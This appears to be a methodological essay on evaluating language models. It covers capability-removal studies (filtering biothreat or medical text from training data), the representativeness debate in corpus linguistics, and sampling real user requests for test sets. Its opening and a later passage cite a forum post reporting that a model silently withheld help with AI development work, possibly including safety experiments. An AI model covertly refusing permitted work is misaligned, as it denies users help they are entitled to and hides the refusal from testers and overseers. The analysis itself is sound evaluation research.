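LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a benchmark that tests capability and caution together, measuring refusals in their own right. This works only if testers can see that a model has withheld help, because otherwise they would mistake the withholding for a lack of ability. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that Fable silently withheld some help with developing advanced language models, although it announced its fallbacks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

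### Models trained without text on biological threats

When a developer removes knowledge from the training data, the model cannot give the answer even when it does not refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on the subject and kept 6,178 after screening.

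Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier. The classifier cleared about half, so the filter removed only 4.96 percent. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, to reach the same number of tokens as without filtering.

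The researchers then tested three areas of knowledge separately:

- For the removed subject, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. It covers knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself harmful.
- For ordinary biology, they used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU.
- For unrelated knowledge, they used 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, along with LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA.

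They left virology and medical genetics out of both MMLU groups, because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio.

An undivided MMLU score would be misleading. If a filter lowers accuracy by 20 points in four of the 57 subjects and changes nothing else, the average over subjects falls by

$$\frac{4 \times 20}{57} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

That looks like a slight general decline, much like the one in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after post-training.

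O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation of unrelated abilities. The table gives scores on the full benchmarks, including all of MMLU. The last row shows an alternative to filtering called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject disrupts its internal processing. That row comes from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the published description of the unfiltered model and its variants.

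| Model | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 43.6% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% |

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. If every subject has equal weight, the four biological subjects would have to fall 24 points on average to account for the whole drop. That is unlikely, because the unfiltered model's average is only 20 points above guessing and the filtered model was still trained on plenty of ordinary biology. The rest of the drop may come from a small loss in neighboring sciences or chance variation between training runs.

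Such variation can be large. The weak-filter model scored seven points higher on LAMBADA than the unfiltered one, although removing papers on viruses should hardly help a model guess the last word of a passage from a novel. This difference accounts for almost all of the weak-filter model's lead in the average across the four benchmarks (57.9 percent, against 56.1). LAMBADA scores seem especially unstable here, since the unfiltered model's had fallen by 16 points during the final stage of training.

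The separate benchmarks are still informative. Circuit breaking lowered the HellaSwag score by more than five points, even though that benchmark's questions about everyday activities have nothing to do with biological threats. Neither filter had a comparable effect.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models had lost the ability to understand the subject or only their knowledge of the facts. They used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked the filtered models these questions with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read and use such material.

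### Questions that give away their answers

A flaw in WMDP-Bio, which tests the subject removed from the training data, made the filtered models look more knowledgeable than they were. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The strongly and weakly filtered models scored 40 and 41 percent, less than this rule scores without any knowledge of biology.

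The researchers made two corrected versions. For the first, they showed three other language models only the answer options, and these models still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. For the second, they used the cloze format, in which the model doesn't see the list of options, and corrected for length. They first dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

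| Model | All questions | 405 giveaway questions | 868 remaining questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strong filter appears to remove less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full test, but it removes all of that advantage on the cloze version. A developer who used only the full test would have concluded that the filtered model had still learned much of the subject.

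The first correction probably removes some real knowledge along with the shortcuts. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the giveaway questions by 24 points, more than on the other questions, so even choosing among the options must take some familiarity with the subject. The three models used to identify the giveaway questions were much larger or much more heavily trained than the models under test, and may have recognized which statements were true.

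The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed practice questions in the test's format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples, which they had first screened with the word list. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, but the gap between them stayed at nearly ten, so lack of practice does not explain it.

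Shortcuts in test questions can also hide an unintended loss of knowledge. If a model can answer questions on ordinary biology from the length or style of the options, its score may stay high even after it has lost some of its knowledge of the subject.

### Removing medicine while keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their medical test texts came from PubMed, the biological ones from bioRxiv, and the unrelated ones from arXiv and the philosophy archive PhilPapers.

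They had a language model remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the other two, then took out stray passages within the remaining documents. Otherwise, some of the intended penalty on medical text would be counted as collateral. If 5 percent of the tokens in the biology papers were medical and the filter raised the loss on those by 2 nats, the measured loss on biology would rise by 0.1 nats even if the model predicted the other tokens as well as before.

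Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered with varying strictness, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medicine, filtering single tokens always gave a lower loss on biology than filtering whole documents. The document classifier marked 18 percent of the training documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical by the researchers' own labels, and they would have preferred to keep the rest.

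Loss alone could exaggerate the effect, because one version of the token filter excludes medical tokens from the training loss. So the researchers also tested their largest models on questions. They first trained them on 122,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice, which raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23 to 66 percent. Without this step, even the unfiltered model would have scored close to chance, and the test could not have shown what the filter removed.

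The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, although token filtering lowered their biology scores only slightly.

Rathi and Radford also had the models write answers to health questions that people often search for, and used another language model to judge them. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The filtering had little effect on answers to general requests.

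A developer would presumably prefer a refusal to an invented answer, but a benchmark with ordinary scoring would give both zero. On a multiple-choice test, a model that invents answers would even score higher than one that refuses, because some of its guesses would be right.

### Where the developer draws the boundary

Whether a penalty is intended or collateral depends on what the developer counts as removed, for example when a filter lowers accuracy by 20 points in four MMLU subjects and by 5 points in six others.

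| Subjects the developer counts as removed | Intended penalty | Collateral penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The four with the largest losses | 1.40 points | 0.53 points |
| All ten | 1.93 points | 0 |

The model and its answers are the same in both rows. By drawing the boundary more widely, the developer makes the collateral penalty disappear.

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical benchmarks. It includes human physiology, virology and neurology but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy. Under this definition, it counts as a success if a model can no longer explain how the kidneys work, although a developer who only wanted to prevent medical advice might consider that an unwanted side effect. The definition suits an experiment on whether filtering works, but it does not determine what a developer should remove from a real product.

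Rathi and Radford count MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions as part of the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues leave them out of both their MMLU groups, so a loss there would not show up in either group's score. This avoids counting an intended loss as collateral damage, but a filter for biological threats is most likely to remove harmless knowledge from these same subjects. The two subjects left in O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary-biology group are much broader, so their scores may not show that loss.

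The word list used by O'Brien and colleagues gives some reason for concern. It includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. On a labeled test set that included ordinary web documents, the list caught 98 percent of documents on the unwanted subject, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were about something else. They deliberately accepted such errors to avoid missing relevant text.

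The researchers also acknowledge that they used WMDP-Bio as their target without trying to settle where the boundary should be. They drew the list from papers in a collection that includes the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions. The low scores therefore show that the filter removed what the test covers, but not whether the test covers the right things.

The same difficulty applies to refusals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that there may be no clear line between developing advanced language models and other AI research, including safety research. A tester who accepts the developer's line would count a blocked safety experiment as an intended refusal. If the developer publishes results for each subject and each refused question, readers who disagree with that line can at least recalculate both penalties.

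## How corpus linguists make a corpus representative

A developer who decides which questions belong to a removed subject also decides what the test should represent. Linguists make the same kind of decision when they compile a corpus, because they use a few million words to draw conclusions about a whole language.

Corpus linguists borrow two terms from survey research. The target population is all the language that the sample should represent, such as all the prose printed in the United States in one year. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw texts, such as a library catalog. Drawing at random keeps researchers from favoring some texts on the list over others, but it cannot include texts that are missing from the list.

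Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, recommends building a corpus in cycles:

1. Define the target population, and list its registers according to the situations in which people use them.
2. Collect a small pilot corpus with texts from each register.
3. Measure how much the linguistic features of interest vary within and between registers.
4. Use these measurements to decide how many texts each register needs, and collect them.
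5. Measure again, and revise the design.

Biber puts the theoretical work first. If the compilers leave a register off their list, later measurements will not reveal that it is missing.

### How many texts a corpus needs

For the fourth step, Biber uses a standard formula from statistics. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a feature's frequency from text to text, and *e* the largest error the researcher will accept. Let *t* be a constant that depends on the desired confidence (about 1.96 for 95 percent). The required number of texts is

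$$n = \left(\frac{t\,s}{e}\right)^2$$

In Biber's data, nouns occurred 180.5 times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 35.6. To estimate that average to within 5 percent, or 9.03 nouns per 1,000 words, a researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 35.6}{9.03}\right)^2 \approx 60 \text{ texts}$$

Conditional clauses averaged only 2.5 per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Estimating that average with the same relative precision takes about 1,190 texts. Rare features tend to vary more in proportion to their average, and the required number of texts rises with the square of that relative variation.

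The formula counts texts rather than words. Taking longer extracts from the same 60 books is a poor substitute for adding more books, because each author's habits recur throughout a book.

The formula also assumes that the texts are a random sample of the population. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, argues that collections of naturally occurring language do not meet the assumptions behind significance tests, and that linguists should therefore stop using them. If Koplenig is right, the formula gives at best a minimum, because it allows for chance differences between texts but not for a sampling frame that omits part of the language.

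### Sampling in proportion to use

Biber rejected proportional sampling for language. Pollsters normally use this method, which gives each group about the same share of the sample as it has in the population. He supposed that about 90 percent of the texts in a language are conversations, so a proportional corpus would consist mostly of conversation. It would give accurate averages for the whole language, but Biber thought that linguists seldom want those and instead want to know how registers differ. Most registers fall within the other 10 percent. If a register accounts for one text in a thousand, a random sample of 500 texts has only a 39 percent chance of including it.

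Biber considered a corpus representative to the extent that it covers the full range of variation in the population. He therefore preferred stratified sampling, in which the compilers decide how many texts to take from each register and then choose those texts at random. He added that books, newspapers and news broadcasts influence people more than their share of all language suggests.

Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, objects that statisticians and the public already understand "representative" to include correct proportions. Changing the definition lets compilers keep an attractive label for corpora that don't meet the usual standard. Váradi also points out that Biber offers no way to measure a register's influence or cultural importance. Compilers who rely on such judgments let personal opinion into a collection that is supposed to provide evidence of how people use language.

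But Váradi concedes that proportional sampling by type of text is impossible too. Nobody knows what share of a year's writing is humorous, for example. To find out, a researcher would need a representative sample, which is what the compilers were trying to build. Váradi proposes sampling speakers instead, because a census gives their age, sex and other characteristics. All the language that a representative group of people produces would be a representative corpus.

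Compilers can avoid much of the dispute by treating collecting and weighting as separate steps. Pollsters often interview extra members of a small group and then weight their answers down to the group's true share. Linguists can do the same with registers. Suppose academic prose has 230 nouns per 1,000 words and conversation has 140. If the language is 90 percent conversation and 10 percent academic prose, the proportional average is 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 230 = 149. Equal weights give 185. Linguists can calculate either average from a corpus with enough texts from both registers, but a small proportional corpus may have too little academic prose to estimate that register's noun rate reliably. Váradi's objection still applies to the weights, since someone has to choose them without knowing the true shares.

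### The Brown Corpus

The compilers of the Brown Corpus, which began the era of computer-based language study in the early 1960s, relied on expert opinion to decide what share of the corpus each kind of text should have. *Manual of Information to accompany A Standard Corpus of Present-Day Edited American English* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) defines the corpus's population as edited English prose first printed in the United States in 1961. The corpus has 1,014,312 words in 500 samples of just over 2,000 words each.

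Six scholars, including Francis and Kucera, met at Brown University in February 1963 and drew up the list of categories. Each then independently suggested how many samples every category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and later adjusted a few. The table combines the three press categories (reportage, editorials and reviews) in one row.

| Category | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
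| Press | 88 | 17.6% |
| Learned writing | 80 | 16.0% |
| Essays, biography and memoirs | 75 | 15.0% |
| Popular lore | 48 | 9.6% |
| Skills and hobbies | 36 | 7.2% |
| Government documents and similar | 30 | 6.0% |
| Religion | 17 | 3.4% |
| General fiction | 29 | 5.8% |
| Adventure and western fiction | 29 | 5.8% |
| Romance | 29 | 5.8% |
| Mystery and detective fiction | 24 | 4.8% |
| Humor | 9 | 1.8% |
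| Science fiction | 6 | 1.2% |

Francis and Kucera used publication figures only for the finer divisions within these categories. They drew the texts at random, mostly from the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. They chose newspapers from the New York Public Library's list of microfilms, and some hobby and popular magazines from the stock of a large second-hand shop in New York. The frame was narrower than the population because it could include only what these libraries and the shop had kept.

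They left out verse because it poses special linguistic problems, drama because it imitates speech, and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. They explain that "standard" in the title expresses a hope that researchers would use the same data, not a claim that the texts are models of correct English.

A British counterpart, the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus, copied the design. ICAME's *The LOB Corpus* reports that the British compilers also took 500 samples in 15 categories, with small changes such as 44 samples of popular lore instead of 48. So the panel's averaged opinions also largely set each category's share of the British corpus.

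### Text that people write and text that people read

The British National Corpus, from the early 1990s, is about a hundred times as large as the Brown Corpus and includes speech. Its compilers had to decide whether to represent the language that people produce or the language that they receive. The two differ greatly because few people write for publication but many read their work, while a private letter usually has one writer and one reader.

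According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, the compilers of the British National Corpus tried to account for both what people read and what people write. Published books and periodicals make up most of the written part, because they represent what people read better than what people write and are easier to obtain. The compilers took about half of the books at random from a catalog of books in print. To fill quotas, they chose the rest from bestseller lists, literary prizes, library loans and university reading collections. They did not follow sales figures strictly, because a few titles sell so many copies that the corpus would have had little variety.

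The compilers agreed that a general corpus should contain a high proportion of speech. But recording and transcribing speech costs far more than acquiring text already in electronic form, so they settled for about 10 percent. In the 2007 edition, speech accounts for 10.4 million of the 98.4 million words.

For about two fifths of the spoken part, the compilers used the method that Váradi favors. They recruited 124 adults from across the United Kingdom, aiming for equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of six age groups and four social classes. The recruits taped their conversations for up to a week. The compilers admit that 1,000 recruits would have given better statistics, but this would have meant transcribing 50 to 100 million words. Despite the careful recruitment, participants from the highest social class supplied 32 percent of the words in the published totals,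 which include some extra recordings of teenagers, and those from the lowest supplied 15 percent.

Sampling speakers misses lectures, court hearings and broadcasts, in which a few people talk and many listen. The compilers collected these separately. For this part they used Biber's approach and set shares by category, with equal targets for education, business, public life and leisure.

Fiction and other imaginative writing make up significantly less than a quarter of published output, but the compilers set their share of the written samples at 25 percent because of literature's cultural influence. Such writing accounts for 19 percent of the written words in the finished corpus.

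The successor project, BNC2014, made a different choice about speech. According to its website, the spoken part contains only informal conversation, because researchers use conversational data more and usually collect their own recordings of settings such as lectures. This reason for choosing registers is practical and does not depend on how much of the language each one makes up.

### Equal shares in a billion words

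The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) has about a billion words. Its compiler, Mark Davies, gave eight genres 120 to 130 million words each. In a review of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, Davies (2023) explains that he began the corpus in 2008 with speech, fiction, newspapers, magazines and academic journals. In 2019 he added film and television subtitles, blogs and other web pages.

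Giving every genre an equal share of a corpus makes genres easy to compare, but splitting a genre raises its combined weight. When Davies separated magazines from newspapers, the two together had twice the weight of fiction. He separated them because he thought the vocabulary of magazines was different enough from that of newspapers.

Davies also asks how narrow a category should be before a general corpus can leave it out. People probably see more restaurant menus in a month than industry reports, which the Brown Corpus includes, and more freeway billboards than poems. But in a billion-word corpus, a section for menus would be tiny next to the others and hard to compare with them. Corpus builders therefore cannot choose genres by audience size alone.

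### Sinclair's rules for choosing texts

Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, is less concerned with the exact share of each kind of text than with how compilers choose individual texts. He wants them to use only external criteria, which concern a text's function in a community, such as whether it is a letter or a lecture, who uses it, and where and when. Internal criteria concern the language in the text. If compilers choose texts because they contain many passive verbs, they cannot then treat the frequency of passives as a finding about those texts.

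Sinclair wants the criteria to be few, simple and separate, partly because each one multiplies the required size of the corpus. Four yes-or-no criteria create 16 combinations. If each combination needs a million words, the corpus needs at least 16 million.

He considers balance even vaguer than representativeness. Roughly, a corpus is balanced if its proportions of different kinds of text match informed judgment. By this standard, he finds most general corpora badly balanced because they contain too little speech. Estimates of the best share of speech range from 50 to 90 percent. He denies that an unlimited language has "correct proportions", but still wants compilers to aim for balance and representativeness when they make decisions.

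Since these decisions are partly subjective, Sinclair insists that compilers document them. An early Cobuild corpus contained a lot of literary fiction because a sponsor thought good writing would reassure users. When the team began work on a grammar for learners of English, it found too many examples of verbs such as "wail", "bark" and "grin" introducing speech. The team had recorded how it built the corpus, so it could trace the bias and roughly correct for it.

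He allows compilers one departure from external criteria, which is to leave out a "rogue" text whose language differs radically from that of the others in its category. He admits that this makes the method less objective. But several similar rogues would mean that the compilers had mistaken two types of text for one.

### The web as a corpus

Sinclair does not count the web as a corpus, because nobody designed it for the study of language and nobody knows its dimensions or which population it samples. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, reply that a corpus is a collection of texts. In their view, arguing over whether a collection counts as a corpus distracts from asking whether it suits a particular task. The complete works of Jane Austen, for example, suit a study of Austen even though they are not a sample of anything.

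They accept that the web represents only itself, but say the same of every other corpus. This goes too far if it means that all collections are equally uninformative. The Brown Corpus has a narrow sampling frame, but its compilers published that frame, so a reader can work out what the corpus leaves out. A search engine user in 2003 could not do this.

Kilgarriff and Grefenstette's counts show how much a corpus's composition matters. In the British National Corpus, "deep breath" occurs 732 times and "prostate cancer" 39 times, a ratio of almost 19. In the 1998 index of the search engine AltaVista, the counts were 54,550 and 40,772, a ratio of only 1.3. Characters in novels often take deep breaths, while health information is plentiful on the web. Differences in date and variety of English may also have contributed, but a larger sample of either collection would not have made the proportions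 agree.

The web's main advantage is its size. Most words occur fewer than 50 times in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, which Kilgarriff and Grefenstette consider too few for stable conclusions. They call for more work on types of web text, some of which linguists have since done. According to Myntti and colleagues, a corpus from 2015 covers the full range of registers on the English-language web, and classifiers trained to recognize registers are now nearly as accurate as people. Corpus compilers can therefore divide a web collection into registers after gathering it, although they cannot include conversations that nobody put online.

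### The right domain and enough text

In *Corpus Representativeness*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) separate two questions that earlier debates often mixed. The first is which kinds of text belong in the corpus (domain considerations). The second is how many texts it needs, given how much the feature under study varies (distribution considerations). Whether a corpus is representative therefore depends on the research question. A newspaper corpus can have enough texts for measuring nouns but too few for measuring conditional clauses, and it is inadequate for measuring anything in conversation.

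Corpus linguists also treat representativeness as a matter of degree. Geoffrey Leech, who co-directed the British counterpart to the Brown Corpus, argued in 2007 that compilers can approach it step by step even if they never fully reach it. This view fits the large projects better than a yes-or-no standard, since all of them made compromises over cost or access.

A corpus can be adequate in either of these ways without being adequate in the other. COCA has ample text, so its distribution is good for most features, but Egbert and colleagues object that it lacks unscripted conversation, emails, text messages and talk at work. Davies answers that he never claimed to cover all of American English, and that COCA's spoken part consists of 127 million words of unscripted conversation from television and radio. Even if that talk is unscripted, the speakers know they have an audience, so more transcripts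 of the same programs would not show how people talk at home.

The science fiction in the Brown Corpus has the opposite problem. It is the right kind of text for studying the genre, but there are only six samples. If nouns vary as much among these samples as in Biber's data, the estimated average number of nouns could be off by about 21 percent in either direction. (With so few texts, *t* rises to 2.57.) Six samples may be a reasonable share of a corpus of American prose and still be too few to describe science fiction. Sinclair therefore warns against comparing parts of a corpus unless the compilers designed each part to stand alone.

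A corpus needs an especially large number of texts to represent words tied to one subject. Davies notes that "gall bladder" and "bile acid" are among the 35 most common pairs of nouns in the academic part of the British National Corpus, and that many such medical terms come from perhaps five to ten texts. That part has 15 million words, but the number of independent texts matters more for representing these terms.

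Davies disputes a claim by Egbert and colleagues that the same British academic section represents academic writing better than COCA's. They treated sequences of two nouns as a mark of academic prose, and Davies counts about 35 of these per 1,000 words in COCA's academic section and about 24 in the British one. The difference is less certain than it looks because the totals may come from Davies's published lists, which leave out pairs that occur fewer than five times in COCA or fewer than twice in the much smaller British section. Relative to section size, the British cutoff is about three times as high, so totals from these lists would understate the British rate more. Even an accurate count would not show which corpus covers academic writing better, because a collection of journal articles can be rich in noun pairs and still contain no textbooks.

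### Why topic is not enough

A corpus could cover every subject in a library catalog and still misrepresent how people use language, because topic mainly determines content words. A research paper on kidney disease and a conversation about it between a patient and a doctor both contain the word "kidney". But the patient and the doctor address each other, respond at once and can point to a scan, so they use many pronouns, questions and unfinished sentences. The researcher has months to revise and writes for strangers, so the paper tends to have long noun phrases and explicit references. These differences would remain if the topic were heart disease.

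These are differences of register. For Biber, the situation behind a register includes who is addressing whom, through what medium and for what purpose, and topic is only one feature among several. Myntti and colleagues, whose experiments with single-register models appear above, cite Biber's 2012 finding that register is among the most important predictors of linguistic variation. They also report that classifiers can recognize registers in languages absent from their training data. This is weaker evidence than a comparison that holds topic constant, because a classifier might partly rely on subject matter that the languages share.

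Sinclair describes a case that comes close to such a comparison. The linguist Roe compiled a million-word corpus of about a dozen physical science textbooks. Their language was similar except in one book from the Open University, which teaches adults at a distance and wanted learning to fit into students' daily lives. Virtually none of that book's features appeared in the others, and Roe had to describe it separately. It shared their subject and broad type of text, but it had different readers and a different style of teaching. A label such as "physics textbook" clearly hid an important difference here, though a single book cannot establish a general rule.

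Sinclair goes further than Biber and rejects topic as a criterion. He argues that people recognize topic mainly by vocabulary, which makes it an internal criterion, and that no two people agree on a full classification of subjects. He would control subject matter only indirectly, for example by collecting the publications of a professional body. The British National Corpus, by contrast, had targets for broad subject areas such as applied science and world affairs, as well as for books, periodicals and other media.

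Topic affects vocabulary. Sinclair reports 27,210 different word forms in a million words of computing English and 69,990 in a million words of general British English. Researchers studying vocabulary therefore have to consider both topic and register, but topic matters less for studying pronouns or sentence structure.

### Language that people should not use

All of these rules serve to describe language as people use it. Sinclair asks whether a corpus of British English should contain more of *The Sun* than of any other source, since the tabloid is said to be what an ordinary English citizen is most likely to read. He does not settle how large its share should be, but he warns that compilers who reject the paper because they would not recommend its style are being prescriptive and risk building a corpus that reflects their own preferences. A filter that removed insults from a corpus of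 conversation would also select texts by the language they contain, which his first principle forbids.

The compilers did exclude some material, but for other reasons. Francis and Kucera left out verse and drama because of their form. The British National Corpus team erased a recording if anyone in it objected, removed full names and addresses, and dropped books when it could not get the copyright owner's permission. Some quarrels may have been lost because an embarrassed speaker objected, but the team erased recordings to respect consent, not to enforce good manners. A rogue text is one that is untypical of its category, so an insult on a forum where insults are common would not qualify.

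The only value judgment that Biber and the British compilers openly make is that influential writing should get more room because of its cultural importance. That judgment does not address whether a speaker should have used a particular expression. The tradition has no method for deciding how often people should insult each other in a given register, though it can help a researcher estimate how often they do.

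A linguist can change what a corpus contains by choosing a different target population, but Sinclair's principles rule out selecting texts from that population for their content. A linguist who wants examples of courteous speech can decide to study calls to a help desk, but must then also accept the calls in which somebody is rude.

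## Building a test set for an aligned model

Someone testing an assistant, unlike a linguist sampling help-desk calls, can treat the two sides of a conversation differently. Users decide what they ask, so the tester should sample requests without filtering them, even for rudeness. The tester can pair these requests with the replies the model ought to write, because the developer decides how it should answer. The target population is good replies to requests that people really make. This breaks Sinclair's rule against selecting texts for their language, but only for the replies.

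Many benchmark builders use data that is easy to get. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Twelve percent relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27 percent did so in part. Just over half chose at least some items to cover a task defined in advance, but only 17 percent drew any at random. These shares are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

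Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared ClimaQA, a benchmark whose questions a language model wrote from textbooks, with about 6,000 real questions that people had put to chatbots. About 60 percent of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real ones. Users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing, and they asked about climate policy and energy, which the benchmark barely covered. The differences in purpose and form of answer remained when the researchers looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so matching the topics would not have been enough. They examined only one benchmark, though they consider it among the most comprehensive on climate.

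### Using records of what people ask

The largest studies of requests come from the companies that run chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 80 percent involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and by July 2025 more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49 percent of messages as asking, 40 percent as doing (such as drafting or programming), and 11 percent as expressing.

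Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by what they produce. The most common outputs are explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). These categories are close to registers, so they are a better starting point for a test set than a list of subjects.

The right population depends on what the model is for. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people who treated ChatGPT as an assistant mostly gave it tasks, such as drafting emails (11.3 percent of conversations) or translating. When people treated it as a companion, 43.3 percent of conversations were roleplay and 24.3 percent concerned mental health. A test weighted for office tasks would measure little of how well a model works as a companion. Use also differs by setting. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as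 likely to have ChatGPT complete a task at work as outside work.

Usage also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The June report found that personal use rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to almost 50 percent at weekends. Just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A tester should therefore sample requests across a whole year and publish the sampling dates.

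Broad categories can hide what people need. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to share their complete histories. The researchers sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and also had a program group similar ones without preset categories. In the program's groups, translation between Urdu and English was the largest use in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category puts questions about symptoms together with questions about religious practice.

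The measured share of expressive use depends on the definition as well as the data. In the donated histories, expressing had grown to about a fifth of conversations in each country, compared with 11 percent of messages in OpenAI's study. But OpenAI counts a message as expressing only if it seeks neither information nor action, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella label whole conversations and count any sharing of emotions, statements or reflections. One of them read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. For example, a user might list symptoms and then ask what a new medicine does. A test with one stratum for emotional support and another for medical questions would miss such conversations, in which the model has to do both.

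### Whom the usage studies miss

The ChatGPT study covered logged-in users over 18 on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. It also excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, according to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*. The newer figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) exclude business accounts and the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. The test set's strata for schoolchildren, company employees and programmers therefore need to be based on other evidence.

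Language is another gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English. The test corpora described in earlier sections are almost entirely English, so reweighting them cannot make them represent this population.

Donated histories also have gaps. The people in the four-country study do small paid jobs online, and two thirds are men. The study does not include people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine.

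Usage logs contain only requests that people thought worth making. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 54,841 repeat users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, taking at most 250 per country so that large countries would not dominate. English was strongly overrepresented in Asian and African countries, and the languages that models handled worst were especially rare. If a developer weights a test set by such logs, those languages count for little, and the test offers little reward for improving a model's performance in them. The same probably applies to requests that models usually refuse, since users learn to stop asking.

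The number of speakers is a better guide than the number of messages for weighting languages and dialects. Váradi proposed sampling speakers, and this applies the same idea to weights. Surveys of people who have given up on chatbots could reveal other requests that are missing from the messages.

Researchers without access to chatbot logs can collect requests on public subjects from online forums for free. Liu and colleagues found that questions in four climate forums on Reddit closely resembled those put to chatbots in topic, purpose and form. This may not hold for private matters such as health.

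### Strata by register, dialect and topic

Once the tester has a population, Biber's next step is to list its registers. For an assistant, these include explanations, reports, emails, advice, stories and casual conversation. Requests and replies need separate descriptions. Anthropic estimates that Claude's replies take about one more year of education to understand than the prompts do. It suggests that register explains part of the gap, since prompts are often terse and informal. The gap almost disappears for emails, blog posts and academic papers.

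Crossing eight registers with four dialects and ten topics would create 320 strata, which is too many. It is more practical to report results separately by register and by dialect, with topics spread evenly within each. It is still worth checking combinations in which people clearly behave differently. In India, 88.6 percent of conversations that asked for a task were in English, compared with 68.7 percent of expressive ones. Most of this difference comes from topic. Within the same group of topics, the typical gap was under one point, but for casual greetings in Nigeria it was 40 points. A test that took all its non-English text from translation tasks would miss such greetings.

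Existing benchmarks cannot fill all the strata. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identified six common uses from surveys and logs, including summarizing and reviewing work, and found benchmarks suitable for comparing models on only four. The tester has to write new items for the rest.

Reused items also reflect the purpose they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model handles large numbers. Processing can cause similar problems. When Magnusson and colleagues reused a published version of the tweets in African-American and White-aligned English, they found that a loading error had turned emojis into strings of hexadecimal code. A model tested on that version would have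 lost points for failing to predict the code. For every stratum, the tester should therefore record where the text came from, who selected it, how they labeled the dialect, and how later processing changed the text.

### What the model should write, understand or not know

The tester next sorts the strata by what the developer wants from the model. Each group needs its own measure.

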